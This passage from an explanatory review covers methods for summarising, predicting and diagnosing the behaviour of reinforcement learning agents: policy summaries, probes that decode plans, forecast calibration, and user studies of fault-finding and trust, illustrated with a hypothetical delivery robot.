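With room for one clip, HIGHLIGHTS would show the robot walking past the stairs, a moment that scores highly only because of an action the robot never takes. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the second-best action instead of the worst for a version of Pacman with nine actions, several of them redundant. For the robot, that score would select the junction, where it makes its only difficult choice. Neither score suits every purpose, since an owner worried about accidents would want to see the stairs.

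If the summary had room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the stairs twice, from two different trips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this repetition by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replacing that one if the new state scores higher. A second visit to the stairs can then only replace the first, which leaves room for the junction.

Both versions rely on the agent's Q-values, so if the agent is badly trained, they may miss the moments that people most want to see. For example, a robot that never learned what happens at the edge of the stairs might give them a low score.

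Summaries can also be made of landmarks, the milestones that an agent tries to reach on the way to its goal, as Saulières describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) picks the demonstrations that would do most to correct the viewer's current beliefs about the agent's rewards. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that most earlier methods need a fixed list of actions to compare, and proposes a measure without this requirement for choosing clips that highlight the differences between two robots.

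### Ranking whole runs

A set of critical moments doesn't show how one decision leads to the next. *Know your Trajectory*, from December 2025, therefore scores entire runs. It multiplies each state's best-minus-worst gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and averages the results over the run:

score of a run = average of [I(s) × |V(s) / V(final state)|]

Here V(s) is the agent's expected total reward from state s onwards. A large gap therefore gets more weight when that reward is high.

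The researchers ranked good and bad runs from throughout an agent's training. In a lunar landing game, the five runs with the highest scores earned 207 points on average and took 319 steps. Ranking by the gap alone selected runs that earned 117 points and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. In a second task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, the two rankings selected runs of similar length (68.8 and 70 steps).

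They then took the best run from each ranking and, at each step, forced the agent to take a different action before letting it continue as usual. Changing the action always led to a worse result in the run chosen by the new score, but sometimes led to a better one in the other run.

This is evidence that the score identifies good runs, but good runs may be the wrong ones to show people who want to predict what the agent will do. The delivery robot's best trips are the ones where the door was open, so an owner who watched only those would never see it turn back. The method is also less useful after training, because a fully trained agent's runs are nearly all of similar quality. The paper reports no test with people.

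### Finding a recorded moment like the present one

A policy summary is the same whatever the agent is doing now. Towers's Dataset Similarity Explanation instead starts from the agent's current situation and looks for a similar one in the recordings:

1. It turns the current observation into a short list of numbers, an embedding, based on the activity inside the agent's neural network.
2. It compares this list with those for all the recorded observations, 60,000 in Towers's tests, and finds the closest.
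3. It plays the 50 steps that followed the closest match, as a five-second video.
4. It repeats the search, leaving out the stretch it has just used, and plays a second video.

The method includes a second video because the same situation can lead to different futures. It needs no simulator and no written knowledge about the game.

Towers also developed two variants. For the skill explanation, software divides the recordings into repeated patterns of behaviour, or skills, and the user sees an example of the skill that the agent seems to be using now. This clip can begin before the matching moment, and its length depends on the skill. The plan explanation adds a description of the skill written by a person. It is based on a network that gives the probability of each skill following another, but the version that Towers tested described only the current skill.

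Twenty-six students compared these explanations with two kinds of saliency map, using moments from three Atari games. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, including "Using the explanation, I can predict the agent's next action".

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plan | 4.0 |
| Dataset similarity | 3.5 |
| Skill | 3.3 |
| Saliency maps (both kinds) | 2.5 |

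When the students chose between two explanations of the same moment, they preferred the videos to the saliency maps 83% of the time on average. The figures for individual pairings are all multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on only about six people's answers.

The plan explanation won the highest ratings even though it was not sound. It depended on skills that the software had found in the game Breakout, which Towers checked by measuring how similar their sequences of actions were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two examples of the software's first skill were less alike on average (0.60) than an example of the first and an example of the second (0.64). Some of the software's skills lasted a single action and others several hundred. When Towers labelled the skills by hand, examples of the same skill were always more alike (0.49 to 0.56) than examples of different skills (0.33 to 0.41).

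The students also only said whether they could predict the next action, and nobody checked whether they were right. Towers later ran an experiment in which people had to identify an agent's goal, so their answers could be marked right or wrong.

### What people learn from summaries

Amir and Amir gave participants a task with a correct answer. They trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better player.

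In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from random moments, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were most misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the hardest comparison was between the two weaker agents, and there the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

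Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a summary has left out.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), tested whether summaries work better with saliency maps laid over the video. Their 133 participants saw five clips of each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, with or without the maps. One of the three Pacman agents was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one was trained on the normal score with an extra penalty for being eaten by ghosts. Participants picked the better player from each pair of agents and named the objects that mattered most to each agent. They gained points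 for right answers and lost points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.7 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.6 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column, so people who saw random clips without maps learned little about which agent was better. Selected clips reliably improved the object scores compared with random clips, with or without maps, and improved people's choice of agent when there were no maps. Saliency maps had no statistically reliable effect on either task.

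The summaries seem to have helped participants recognise what an agent was trying to get, such as power pills, while the maps seem to have helped some of them notice that an agent relied mainly on the area around Pacman. Participants also described the agents' strategies somewhat better in writing when the maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, though this could be chance. But they had trouble using the maps. Huber and colleagues think that highlights are hard to follow in a moving picture, and one participant couldn't tell whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better than one that focused on a small area.

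Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with charts that split the Q-values by source of reward, and asked people to rank each agent's priorities. People ranked them more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones in Pacman (159 participants), but not in a motorway driving game (127 participants), where the agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. In both games, people did better with the charts, which accompanied still images, than with either kind of clip. However, the task favoured the charts, because a chart of expected rewards shows an agent's priorities almost directly.

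A more recent alternative is to have a language model summarise the agent's behaviour in writing. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, those given the text did not do statistically significantly better than those given the video. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, but the model had received only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses.

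These four studies show that well-chosen clips can help people compare agents and recognise their aims. Both abilities are useful for prediction, but none of the studies tested whether people could predict an agent's next action.

### When the past is a poor guide

People who use a recording to predict an agent's behaviour assume that the agent will do again what it did before. Towers explicitly assumes that a fixed agent should behave similarly in similar situations. The prediction can therefore fail in several ways.

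Two situations can look alike and still turn out differently. At the junction, the robot can't see whether the door is locked, so its current observation matches recordings of trips where the door was open and trips where it was locked. If the search picks two of them at random, there is a 64% chance that both videos show an open door (0.8²) and a 4% chance that both show a locked one. The owner would see both possibilities only 32% of the time, and even then they would look equally likely.

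The situation may also be missing from the recordings. An event that occurs in one run out of 100 has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 runs (0.99⁵⁰). The similarity search will still return its closest match, and the video won't indicate whether that match is poor.

Highlights can also mislead people about how often something happens, because they aren't chosen by frequency. The robot passes the stairs only on the 20% of trips when it finds the door locked, but one of the two clips in a short summary would show them. Random clips give a fairer picture of ordinary behaviour, but people learned less from them in most of the experiments. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is. A caption such as "20 of the last 100 trips" would do this for the stairs.

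Accurate clips of individual agents can mislead people about how the agents behave as a group. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately may not reflect what the agents are most likely to do together. For instance, two robots might each use a narrow corridor more than any other route but never enter it at the same time.

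Finally, the agent may change after it is recorded. Amir and Amir's three Pacman agents differed only in how long they had trained, and the one trained longest scored 69% more than the one trained least. People would learn little about an agent that has played 2,000 games from a summary made after 200. Amir and Amir avoided this problem by making their summaries once training had finished. The runs that *Know your Trajectory* ranks come from throughout training, so the one it selects may show a policy that the agent no longer follows. If the delivery robot keeps learning on the job, its owner needs to know when each clip was recorded and whether the robot would still make the same choice.

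## How accurately can an agent's future actions be predicted?

After watching clips of old trips, the delivery robot's owner still has to guess what the next trip will be like. With a forecast such as "I will take the short corridor and deliver in 4 steps", the owner doesn't have to guess, but the forecast is useful only if the robot then behaves as described. Researchers can measure how often this happens by predicting an agent's actions, letting it act, and comparing the predictions with what it did.

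### Predicting actions and predicting events

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define two prediction problems. Let Sₜ and Aₜ be the current state and action, and let h be the horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. Predicting actions means estimating the probability of each possible sequence of the next h actions:

P(Aₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₂, …, Aₜ₊ₕ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

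Predicting an event, such as a car running a red light within the next minute, means estimating the probability that it happens at least once within the horizon:

P(g(Sₜ₊ₖ, Aₜ₊ₖ) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to h | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Here g is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. By contrast, the expected number of visits in Yau and colleagues' belief maps can be greater than 1, so it isn't a probability.

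Suppose the robot is taking its first step into the short corridor. Its next action is certain, because it has one more step to take before the door. The two actions after that depend on the door, so the best prediction of all three actions is right on only 80% of trips, however well the predictor knows the robot.

### Four agents that push boxes

Chung and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. They compared four agents:

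| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in a learned world model, using a fixed search method | The simulated future that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Also uses a learned world model, but learns for itself how to search | All simulated futures and a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no world model, but runs several rounds of computation before each move | The network's activations after every round |
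| IMPALA | Has neither a world model nor extra rounds | The activations of one late layer |

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate neural network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 steps of play and tested it on 10,000 more. Its task was to predict the next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. To test event prediction, the researchers coloured a random empty square blue and had the predictor estimate whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The agents always took their highest-rated action, so their choices added no randomness.

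The predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time with access to MuZero's plan. If mistakes at each step were independent, it would have gotten about 83% and 97% of individual actions right, respectively.

The plan helps so much because MuZero usually follows it. MuZero plays the move its search tried most often, and the plan, which is the most-visited future in that search, starts with this move and continues with the moves tried most often after it. The predictor can therefore mostly copy the plan instead of working out the result of the search from the board. The plan is sometimes wrong because MuZero searches again after every move and may then choose a different one. Thinker's plans improved predictions by a similar amount.

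Hidden activations improved action prediction only moderately for DRC and IMPALA. The activations might contain a plan or just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues class IMPALA as an agent that doesn't plan, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of planning.

The activations did not help to predict visits to the blue square. The square had no effect on the reward, so the networks probably ignored it. Similarly, a robot's activations might not help its owner predict something the owner cares about but the reward doesn't cover, such as whether the robot will drive over a carpet with muddy wheels.

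### Simulating the agent, and making the simulator worse

Chung and colleagues also trained a world model for DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. These predictions were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model was nearly perfect, so the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one did next.

The researchers then made the world model less accurate in three ways:

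- They made its network smaller, after which it could show a box passing through a wall.
- They replaced a random 25% of the agent's actions with doing nothing. The world model could give only one outcome for each action, so it could not represent this.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position.

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they relied on plans than when they relied on simulations. MuZero's search can still work when the world model predicts the board incorrectly, as long as its reward estimates are good. A simulated agent has to act on those incorrect predictions, which may look unlike anything in its training. Neither approach was consistently better for predicting events, since knowing the agent's moves doesn't help much if the world model gets the blue square's position wrong.

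The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers tested plans on two of the agents and simulations on the other two, so part of the difference could come from the agents themselves. The 87% is also the accuracy of a neural network, so it measures how much information a plan contains, and people reading the same plan might do worse.

### Reading planned moves from a network's activations

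Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether DRC's activations do contain a plan. Each of the network's three layers has the same layout as the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activations. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for a single square to answer one of two questions:

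- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?
- In which direction will it next push a box off this square, if ever?

The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. "Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always gave that answer could be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares where an answer applies and seldom gives that answer elsewhere. The table shows the range of F1 scores for the four directions.

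| What the probe read | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the second layer | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| The board itself | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |

Together, the answers for all 64 squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The decoded plans often contain mistakes, mostly about how the agent will walk between pushes, but the agent nearly always corrects them later. A plan decoded at the first step may therefore still change. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the extra computation made its plans more accurate.

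A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information it decodes, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's activations. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved 90% to 99% of levels by walking the long route and 56% to 81% by pushing a box along the long route. With random patterns of similar size, the success rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing. This is good evidence that the decoded plans influence what the agent does.

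### A map rather than a list

A plan could also be a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained larger probes that read a whole layer and predicted the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes that read the board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes.

DRC therefore seems to store something like a map with arrows. Predicting the next five actions means following the arrows and working out which path the agent will take first. This may be why DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues' predictor less than MuZero's ready-made list did. The probe result is evidence against a stored list in DRC but doesn't rule one out, because these simple probes would miss information stored in a more complicated form.

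*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the map does contain a rough order. It showed that many of the 32 numbers for each square can be read without a probe, because each stands for movement in one direction. Some predict moves in the next 10 steps and others predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square at different times, the long-term numbers hold the second move until the first is over.

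The researchers also worked out much of how the network builds its plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the values stored in the 59 sets of numbers that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 sets. Changing the numbers for the agent's own movement redirected it in 53% of cases, compared with 21% when the researchers used a probe's pattern. They think the probe's pattern worked less often because probes also rely on activations that merely accompany the plan.

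In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They did best at decoding planned moves but missed the two-way search, so AI can already do part of this work but still struggles to identify the mechanism.

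### When the decoded plan isn't what happens

The best time to read a plan depends on the agent. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared newer Sokoban networks using probes like Bush and colleagues'. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels.

Distant moves are also harder to decode. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Probes became less accurate with each move further ahead, but they could still find some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The network also represented alternative lines of play, so a decoded move may belong to a line the network won't choose.

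*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found a more serious problem in the same network. In thousands of chess puzzles, the winning move was the network's first choice in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another, often quieter, move. The network's representation of the winning line was intact, and shifting its activations away from safe play restored the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. A prediction based on the plan in the middle layers would therefore have been wrong. The researchers studied the network without the search that normally accompanies it.

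Probes can also decode language models' plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid. Probes decoded longer plans more accurately before the model wrote out its reasoning, and the next action more accurately afterwards.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used probes to forecast how a model would behave at the end of its answer, such as whether it would refuse a request. Across ten attempts at each prompt, the behaviour varied for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. After each sentence, the probes estimated the probability of the behaviour, and identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time.

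Probes trained to detect the same behaviour in finished answers were much worse at forecasting it. In these models, at least, detecting a behaviour and predicting it depend on different information.

The forecast probabilities were off by about 0.1 to 0.2 in realistic tasks and 0.2 to 0.3 in multiple-choice questions. Some of this error comes from the test itself, because Kortukov and colleagues estimated each true probability from only ten attempts. If the true probability is one half, such an estimate is off by 0.12 on average.

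### Where forecasts go wrong

Someone who knows a robot's plan perfectly can still mispredict its actions if they don't know whether a door is locked. An agent can also be hard to predict because it picks its actions at random or, like a language model, can answer the same prompt in different ways.

Forecasts can also be wrong because the agent replans. The robot replans when it finds the door locked, but MuZero can change its plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. Updating the forecast after every move reduces this error, but it does little to help someone who has already acted on the old forecast.

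Simulations have the further problem that each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors build up. Suppose a world model makes a new error of at most ε at each step and multiplies existing errors by at most c. After h steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + c + c² + … + cʰ⁻¹) = ε(cʰ − 1)/(c − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of this bound. If the model misplaces the robot by 1 cm per step and each step multiplies the earlier error by at most c = 1.2, the total error could reach 7.4 cm after 5 steps and 187 cm after 20. If c is 0.8, it never exceeds 5 cm. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found both patterns in its measurements. One world model was accurate at first but its errors grew exponentially, while three others got worse more slowly. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell, probably because the object came to rest.

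A planner can make such errors worse by favoring plans that rely on them. If the robot's world model contained a gap in a wall that isn't there, the robot would plan to go through it because that route looked shortest, and its forecast would be too optimistic. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes remedies including comparing the predictions of several models, looking less far ahead and returning regularly to real observations.

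Other agents are harder to predict because they have their own plans, which the robot can't inspect. For example, the robot may have to wait for someone pushing a trolley in the corridor. People may also react to the forecast. If the robot announces that it is taking the short corridor, the caretaker might unlock the door, and a forecast that was right when the robot made it would become wrong.

### A correct forecast before a surprising run

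Suppose the robot gives its owner this forecast at the junction: "I will take the short corridor. Based on my last 100 trips, there is an 80% chance that I will deliver at step 4. If the door is locked, I will turn back and deliver at step 12." The door turns out to be locked, and the parcel arrives 8 steps later than the owner hoped. The forecast was still correct. Over ten trips, there is an 89% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

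The wording separates the robot's settled choice from the uncertain state of the door. It also gives a time for each outcome and the evidence behind the probability.

A single trip can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. A robot that always gave the door a 100% chance of being open would be exactly right on four trips out of five. Comparing the two robots fairly requires many trips and a suitable way to score their forecasts.

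### Scoring a forecast's probabilities

The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)² over many forecasts. Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. A forecast of 80% for the robot's door has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.20. When there are several possible actions, the version in *ForecastCompass* (2026) adds up the squared errors for all of them. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

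*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that those given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes how the Brier score splits into two parts. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and the refinement part measures how much uncertainty would remain if the probabilities were corrected.

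Suppose the junction has a lamp that is lit on 80% of trips. The door is open on 95% of trips when the lamp is lit and on 20% when it isn't, so it is still open on 80% of all trips.

| Forecast that the door is open | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100% if lit, 0% if not | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 95% if lit, 20% if not | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

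The third forecast is overconfident, but it scores much better than the calibrated forecast of 80% because it uses the lamp. Its overconfidence can still lead to bad decisions. An owner whose parcel must arrive within 10 steps would trust the 100% forecast, choose the short corridor whenever the lamp was lit, and miss the deadline on one in 20 of those trips, although the long corridor would always have met it.

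Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If the true chance that the door is open is 80%, it will typically be open on 72 to 88 of 100 trips, so 100 trips are too few to reliably tell a forecast of 80% from one of 85%. When forecasts take many different values, researchers group them into ranges, such as 70% to 80%, and compare the average forecast in each range with how often the event happened.

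Chung and colleagues reported accuracy and F1 scores, neither of which measures calibration. A predictor that gets 87% of MuZero's five-action sequences right could still assign a probability of 99% to every prediction. An owner deciding whether to stop an agent needs to know which predictions are doubtful, because stopping it on a false alarm also has drawbacks.

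## Do accounts of past behaviour help people find faults and judge an agent?

When the delivery robot takes 12 steps instead of 4, its owner may want to know what went wrong, fix it and decide whether to rely on the robot next time. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with all three tasks. Diagnosis and repair have right answers, so experiments can measure success objectively. Trust is harder to study because more trust is better only if the agent deserves it, and most experiments measure trust with ratings.

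### Naming a robot's fault and its remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked what people without technical training need to know when a robot gets stuck. They varied whether the explanation included the last step that had succeeded (history) and the circumstances that made the next one fail (context). For the delivery robot at the locked door, the four versions would be:

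| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| **Without history** | "I could not reach the delivery point." | "I could not reach the delivery point because the door is locked." |
| **With history** | "I walked up the short corridor but could not reach the delivery point." | "I walked up the short corridor but could not reach the delivery point because the door is locked." |

Participants watched a simulated robot fail to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They first named the cause of six failures and suggested a remedy for each, without receiving an explanation. They then did the same for twelve more failures, this time with one of the four versions of the explanation or, in a comparison group, with none. Das and colleagues excluded 10 people who had made no mistakes in the first part and measured how much the other 70 improved.

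People who received context improved more at naming the fault than people whose explanations lacked it. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation. The evidence that history helps is weaker, because about half of the people who received it also received context. As a group, they did better on both tasks than people with no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend combining context and history. Their results show that the combination is better than no explanation, but not that history adds anything once people have context.

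The "context" explanations also included the cause of the failure. For example, if the robot reports that an object is hidden from view, it has already given the answer to the first question. Choosing a remedy takes a further step, so it tests understanding better. The combined version was especially useful for internal faults, such as a controller error, which people can't see by looking at the scene.

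In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations from data about the robot's state. The failures took place in an office, but the network had trained only on data from the kitchen. Participants named faults better with these explanations than with none. They did about as well as with hand-written ones, but each group had only 12 to 15 members, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The researchers had trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the office failures that participants then saw. On average, the ten versions explained 82% of those failures correctly.

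### More confident but no more accurate

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted the four versions for a simulated inspection robot that works out of its operator's sight. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal. For each of five failed missions, participants watched a video, chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the explanation and answered again. Comparing the two answers separates the effect of the explanation from what people had learned by watching.

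The table compares each version with the control group, using 238 sets of responses. Fault identification is an objective measure, while confidence and trust are ratings.

| Explanation | Fault identification | Confidence | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action only | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| With context | Better | Higher | No reliable difference |
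| With history | No reliable difference | Higher | No reliable difference |
| With history and context | Better | Higher | Higher |

Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust and confidence and helps people keep an accurate picture of the robot, but only if the explanation also includes context. The gain in accuracy seems to come from the context, since both versions that included it improved fault identification and the paper reports no reliable difference between them.

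The confidence results fit the conclusion less well, because confidence also rose when people received only the history. Their accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly. For a robot with a low battery, the history described how the robot set off, slowed down and stopped, which the video had already shown. A coherent story may have made people surer of their first guess without giving them new evidence. This could matter in practice, because an owner who is certain the delivery robot has a flat battery is unlikely to check the door.

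Only the combined version reliably raised trust. The experiment can't show whether that trust was justified, because all five missions had failed and nobody had to decide whether to send the robot out again.

### Showing what the agent needed

People can also see everything that happened and still miss the cause. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of agents failing to make coffee in a game world, and four snapshots from each run. Someone had moved, blocked or removed an object the agent was used to. One group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action.

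The pictures come from a reverse world model, which starts from the state the right action would have led to and generates the state that should have come before it. For the delivery robot, a picture of an open door would appear beside the snapshot of the locked one.

Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. People who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots. They did better in all four scenarios, but only 27% of the people with pictures noticed the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need. People who saw the pictures also rated themselves more satisfied and more trusting of the system, and rated the task less demanding. They took about as long as the others.

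Both groups had the same history, so the gain came from the added comparison. The gain may be smaller for other agents, because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout. As a result, the picture of what the agent needed was close to a picture of the room before anyone tampered with it.

### Reviewing decisions step by step

A good explanation may be of little use to someone who doesn't know where to look in it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s for its soldiers. After a facilitator has introduced the rules and the agent's objective, the reviewer works through the same questions for each decision:

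1. What should happen?
2. What did happen?
3. Why did it happen?
4. What would you change?

The review ends with the reviewer's overall lessons about the agent. In two qualitative studies, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then ran a controlled test with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. Participants watched an agent lose a game of StarCraft II. The game paused at two of the agent's decisions so that they could inspect part of its search tree, which showed the moves it had considered, the positions it had predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The two trees contained ten faults in total. For example, the agent predicted that a building would produce two new soldiers in one round, when it can produce only one. The faults had arisen naturally in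 training, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

All participants saw the same trees. The review group had to answer the questions about each problem they reported and finish one row of the tree before starting another. They could also label the problems. The comparison group answered fewer questions and could move around the tree freely.

| | With the review | Without it |
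|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

These measures are objective and allow partial credit for a fault that someone located but didn't fully describe. The review group found more faults without becoming less precise, so they weren't just reporting indiscriminately. They also did better on each of the ten faults. But they still missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong or repeated earlier ones.

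Both groups had the same information, so the advantage came from the review procedure rather than from history, a stated cause or added context. The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The review group spent longer on the task, which may explain some of the benefit. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, although 14 people didn't fill in that questionnaire. People who labelled problems with ideas from the game, arithmetic or AI tended to find more faults, but a better understanding of the agent could explain both the labelling and the number of faults found.

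The study also only partly tests backward-looking explanations. Participants reviewed decisions the agent had already made, but the faults were in its predictions, which a plain log of its moves would not have contained.

Reviewers can also request particular moments from the record. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool for this, ASQ-IT, and a study in which 13 graduate students looked for the event that triggered a driving agent's bad behaviour. One agent drove normally until it was in the second lane and alongside another car, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students could request clips with a chosen start, end and condition, while five watched a fixed set chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. One student watched 12 clips that matched a suspected trigger, saw the same lane change in all of them and became so confident that they never tested the last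 option. Requesting clips is a reasonable way to find a fault, but it can confirm a wrong guess if the person requests only cases that fit it.

### From finding a fault to fixing it

None of these participants repaired anything. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that tests repair. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it could use as often as its budget allowed. The score would be how well the repaired agent performs. One broken agent has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and another has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes it settle for small rewards nearby.

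The coding model may find such errors by reading the program, so the benchmark includes a comparison in which the model gets no explanation method. As of August 2026, Rachum and colleagues had published the design but no results. A method that helps a coding model may not help a person, though they argue that coding models are taking over much of this work.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests diagnoses of why agents failed at software tasks. Each diagnosis must name one step and a different action for it. The test restores the situation just before that step, substitutes the action and lets the agent continue. The score is the share of replays in which the agent completes its task.

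This test is stricter than asking whether a diagnosis sounds right, but it rewards hindsight. If it scored the delivery robot's return instead, it would favour switching to the long corridor on the trip when the door was locked, even though the short corridor was the better choice at the junction.

### When a full explanation did worse than none

People who aren't trying to repair an agent may still want to judge whether it did the right thing. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested whether explanations based on the goals and beliefs in the agent's program help them do so. Winikoff collected 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. Participants read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none.

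In one case, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand because it had no mixer. The contrastive explanation included only that reason. The full one also included the robot's goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes.

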